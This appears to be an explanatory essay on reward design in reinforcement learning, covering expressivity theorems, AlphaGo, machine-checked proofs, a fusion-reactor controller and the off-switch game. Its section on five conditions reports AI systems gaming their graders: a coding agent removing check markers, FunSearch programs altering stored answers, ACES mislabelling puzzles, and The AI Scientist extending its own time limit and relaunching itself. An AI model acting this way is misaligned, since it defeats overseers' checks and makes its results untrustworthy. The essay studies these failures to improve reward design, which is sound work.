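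Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that an agent maximising almost any reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities it needs to do so, including perception, memory and language. A squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Even a reward of one point per round pebble could lead an agent to study tides, use tools and found a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues present this as a conjecture and don't guarantee how fast any agent would learn.

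A designer can't tell from either claim which reward to choose. If many different rewards produce similar abilities, as Silver and colleagues suggest, then an agent's competence is not evidence that its reward was good.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known warning in AI safety, the superintelligent agent that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Their main technical objection is that a single number has to combine conflicting aims. Designers usually combine them with a weighted sum, but some good compromises never get the highest score, whatever the weights.

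Suppose a self-driving taxi can make a fast trip that scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a gentle trip that scores 0 and 10, or a balanced trip that scores 4 and 4. If speed has a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w, the trips earn rewards of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so the taxi never makes the balanced trip, even if most passengers would choose it.

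This limit applies to weighted sums. A single number can still favor the balanced trip if the designer rewards the lower of the two scores, which gives that trip 4 and the others 0. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as ranking options by safety and using speed only to break ties. In general, no single number can represent such priorities, but with a short list of options, a very large weight on safety produces the same order.

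### What a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They consider preferences between histories, meaning everything that happens to an agent, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

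1. Completeness: any two options compare, even if only as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
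5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event.

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, and they guarantee that every whole history has a numerical value. The designer could then reward each step by the change it makes to that value, but calculating the change might require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes this need, because it implies

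value(event, then history) = r(event) + γ(event) × value(history)

This is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from one event to another.

Some reasonable requirements break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average speed with an average risk of at most 1. Plan A has a speed of 5 and a risk of 1, and plan B has a speed of 8 and a risk of 2. The company chooses A because B exceeds the risk limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi parked on half of all days, when its speed and risk are both 0. Plan A then averages 2.5 for speed and 0.5 for risk, while plan B averages 4 and 1. Both plans are now within the limit, so the company chooses B.

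No reward can reproduce both choices, because adding the same parked days to each plan can't change which one has the higher expected reward. The company's preferences violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why a limit on an average is not always equivalent to a single reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an even simpler task that no reward of this kind can express. Suppose a robot passes two doors every night and must leave exactly one open, no matter which. It reaches both doors whatever it does, and its reward at each door depends only on what it does there. Let A and B be its rewards for leaving the first and second doors open, and let a and b be its rewards for shutting them. The total rewards of the two acceptable policies and of the two unacceptable ones are

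acceptable: (A + b) + (a + B)

unacceptable: (A + B) + (a + b)

Both lines add up to A + a + B + b. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first line would be larger, so no reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only rescales the rewards at each door.

The robot can learn this task if its state includes what it did at the first door. The designer can then reward it for doing the opposite at the second. A language model's state already includes all the text so far, so a reward for the whole answer avoids this particular limit.

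Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that, given a complete description of the environment, finds a suitable reward for a task or establishes that none exists. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who knows exactly what behaviour they want, but not where the agent will work, may therefore be unable to write one correct reward.

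### Go: the result is the goal

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Go players learn to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that the move helped win the game and that players now consider it reasonable.

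A reward for playing like a human expert would have penalised this move. AlphaZero, a later program, receives 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, so it can use any legal strategy that wins. Silver and colleagues point out that earlier researchers treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned them together, and also learned to play safe when ahead, which a reward for the size of the lead might have discouraged.

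A reward that comes only at the end of a long game is usually hard to learn from. Self-play, in which the program plays against itself, makes this much easier. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results don't show which of the beginner's moves were better. In self-play, the opponent improves as the program does, so the program wins about half its games at every stage and doesn't need a separate score for partial progress.

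### Mathematics: a program checks the proof

In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how PSI's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The full proof is also written in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step.

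The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if the output varies enough across the inputs, at least one input must have a substantial influence, meaning that flipping it tends to change the output. This influence is at least 1/poly(d), where d is the polynomial's degree and poly(d) grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

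Aaronson also recalls an attempted solution from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. A mathematician can find a flawed argument convincing, but a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day, then improved it twice, and every version passed the Lean check.

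People can trust a machine-checked proof without reading it, as long as they read the formal statement of the theorem and its definitions to check that they mean what mathematicians intended. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Lean can't check whether the statement and definitions match what mathematicians intended, and a mistaken definition could make a hard problem trivial. This risk is smaller for a famous conjecture, which many experts can state precisely, than for new software, where writing down the correct requirements may be most of the work.

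Checking a proof in parts also makes the search easier. In the earlier example of a twenty-step proof, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in ninety. If it can check each step and retry the ones that fail, it needs about 25 step attempts in total. This assumes the model already has the right list of steps to prove. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help to prove the theorem, so finding useful intermediate results still takes exploration.

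### The fusion reactor: a missing cost

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma in place. DeepMind worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center to train a neural network to control the coils. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a neural network would work. The first successful network kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

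Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, explains in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the network had stabilised the plasma using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again because it might eventually break the machine. The team removed the network's access to those coils and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

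The original reward measured effects on the plasma but not on the reactor. The physicists could correct the omission because they recognised the danger and knew which coils caused it. Removing the coils also ruled out any safe uses they might have had. A penalty for strain could have allowed those uses, but only if the physicists could measure strain reliably.

### Five conditions for a sound reward

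The three cases suggest five conditions under which a fixed reward is a reasonable choice:

| Condition | Go | Machine-checked proof | Fusion reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure matches the goal even under strong optimisation | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is correct | Not until the team removed the coils |
| The search can find partial progress | Yes, against equal opponents | Partly, by proving intermediate results | Yes, by keeping the plasma stable for longer |
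| Errors are reversible or contained | Yes, the program can play again | Yes, the checker rejects a bad proof | Partly, because strain could break the machine |
| Use resembles training | Yes, unless an opponent plays very unusually | Yes, the same rules of proof apply | Only tests on the real reactor can confirm this |
| The agent cannot alter the grader | Yes, the rules are fixed | Yes, if the checker is protected | Yes, if its sensors and records are protected |

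Neither the boat that circled a lagoon nor the language model that turned every story into a wedding met the first condition. Rainbow Teaming, a system in Dharna and colleagues' collection, didn't meet it either. The system searched for prompts that made a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored each answer by the probability that it was unsafe. The search found strange prompts that led the second model to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with useless attacks. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers and was harder to fool.

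The hard maze, where the distance score was a misleading objective, broke the second condition. This usually wastes effort without causing harm.

An agent that destroys itself while exploring breaks the third condition. Containment is especially useful when the designer is unsure whether the first holds, because it leaves time to correct the measure. When an experiment ran past its two-hour limit, The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning research, edited its code to extend the limit to four hours. In another run, it kept relaunching its own program until it crashed. Both runs took place in a restricted environment, where the researchers could easily spot and fix the problems.

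The CoinRun experiment did not meet the fourth condition, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training but not afterwards. A reward-seeking language model is a harder case, because the grader it learned to satisfy may be absent in ordinary use.

The coding agent that removed the markers used to check its work broke the fifth condition, and FunSearch sometimes did too. FunSearch's mathematical rule left little room for cheating, but the software that applied the rule was less secure. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some of its programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

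ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, violated the same condition even though its grader did not change. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. The first began adding comments describing its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

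### When several aims conflict

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a way to test whether one score is good enough for a task with several aims. The score must pass three tests:

1. It ranks possible actions much as the responsible people or institutions would, with an average rank correlation of at least ρ.
2. The highest-scoring action breaks a binding rule with a probability of at most ε.
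3. Under unusual or hostile conditions, the correlation falls by no more than δᵣ and the probability of breaking a rule rises by no more than δ꜀.

The designer chooses all four limits. These tests are more useful than asking whether a score seems sensible, but the first can miss the kind of error that matters most when an agent maximises the score. Suppose a score puts the worst of 100 actions first and ranks the other 99 in the correct order. Its rank correlation with the correct order is still 0.94, yet an agent that maximises it always takes the worst action. The second test catches this only if that action breaks a rule, so a designer should also check the quality of the highest-scoring actions.

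Zhou and colleagues also give a short proof that a score can fail because it leaves out context. Suppose an assistant can either give a caller a phone number or refuse. The number belongs to a shop in one case and is a person's private number in the other. If the assistant scores each action only for helpfulness and accuracy, the scores may be the same in both cases. If they are, every weighted sum of those scores is highest for the same action in both, although the assistant should give out only the shop's number.

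Adding privacy to the score would solve this example, just as adding memory solves the problem of the two doors. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can work if it includes everything relevant, but knowing what is relevant before something goes wrong is difficult. They therefore outline a system that first works out which aims and rules apply, then chooses an action, such as asking a question, refusing or referring the decision to a person.

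Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the aims separate during training. The agent learns a range of policies with different trade-offs, and people can later switch policies without retraining the agent. This makes the trade-offs easier to see and change, but only among aims that someone has measured. Separate scores for stability and energy use would not have revealed the strain on the fusion reactor.

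They also argue that an agent should hand a decision back to people when it is too unsure which trade-off those people want. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down safely or ask someone what to do, but there may be no time for either if the parrot flies straight into the production line.

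### Leaving the agent uncertain about the reward

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason for an agent to defer to people. The agent doesn't know exactly what a person wants, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as information about the reward.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Taking it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the agent lets the person decide, and the person always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore does best by letting the person decide.

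If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of asking falls to 8 − 12e. Asking is still better than acting as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time.

The main objection is that this depends on the agent's prior, the beliefs it starts with. Let q be the agent's probability that the action is harmful. As long as acting looks better than switching off, asking a perfectly reliable person adds 20q to the expected value. If the time and effort of asking subtract half a point, the agent asks only when q is above 2.5%. An agent that starts with q at 1% will act without asking, even if the action is harmful. If q starts at zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence.

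*Inverse Reward Design*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the same idea to a reward that the designer has already written. The agent treats the reward as evidence about the intended goal in the training environment, not as a complete description of that goal. For example, if the training environment had no lava, the reward gives little information about lava, so a cautious agent avoids it. This works only if the agent considers possible goals in which lava matters. A designer who forgot lava when writing the reward might also leave it out of the goals the agent considers.
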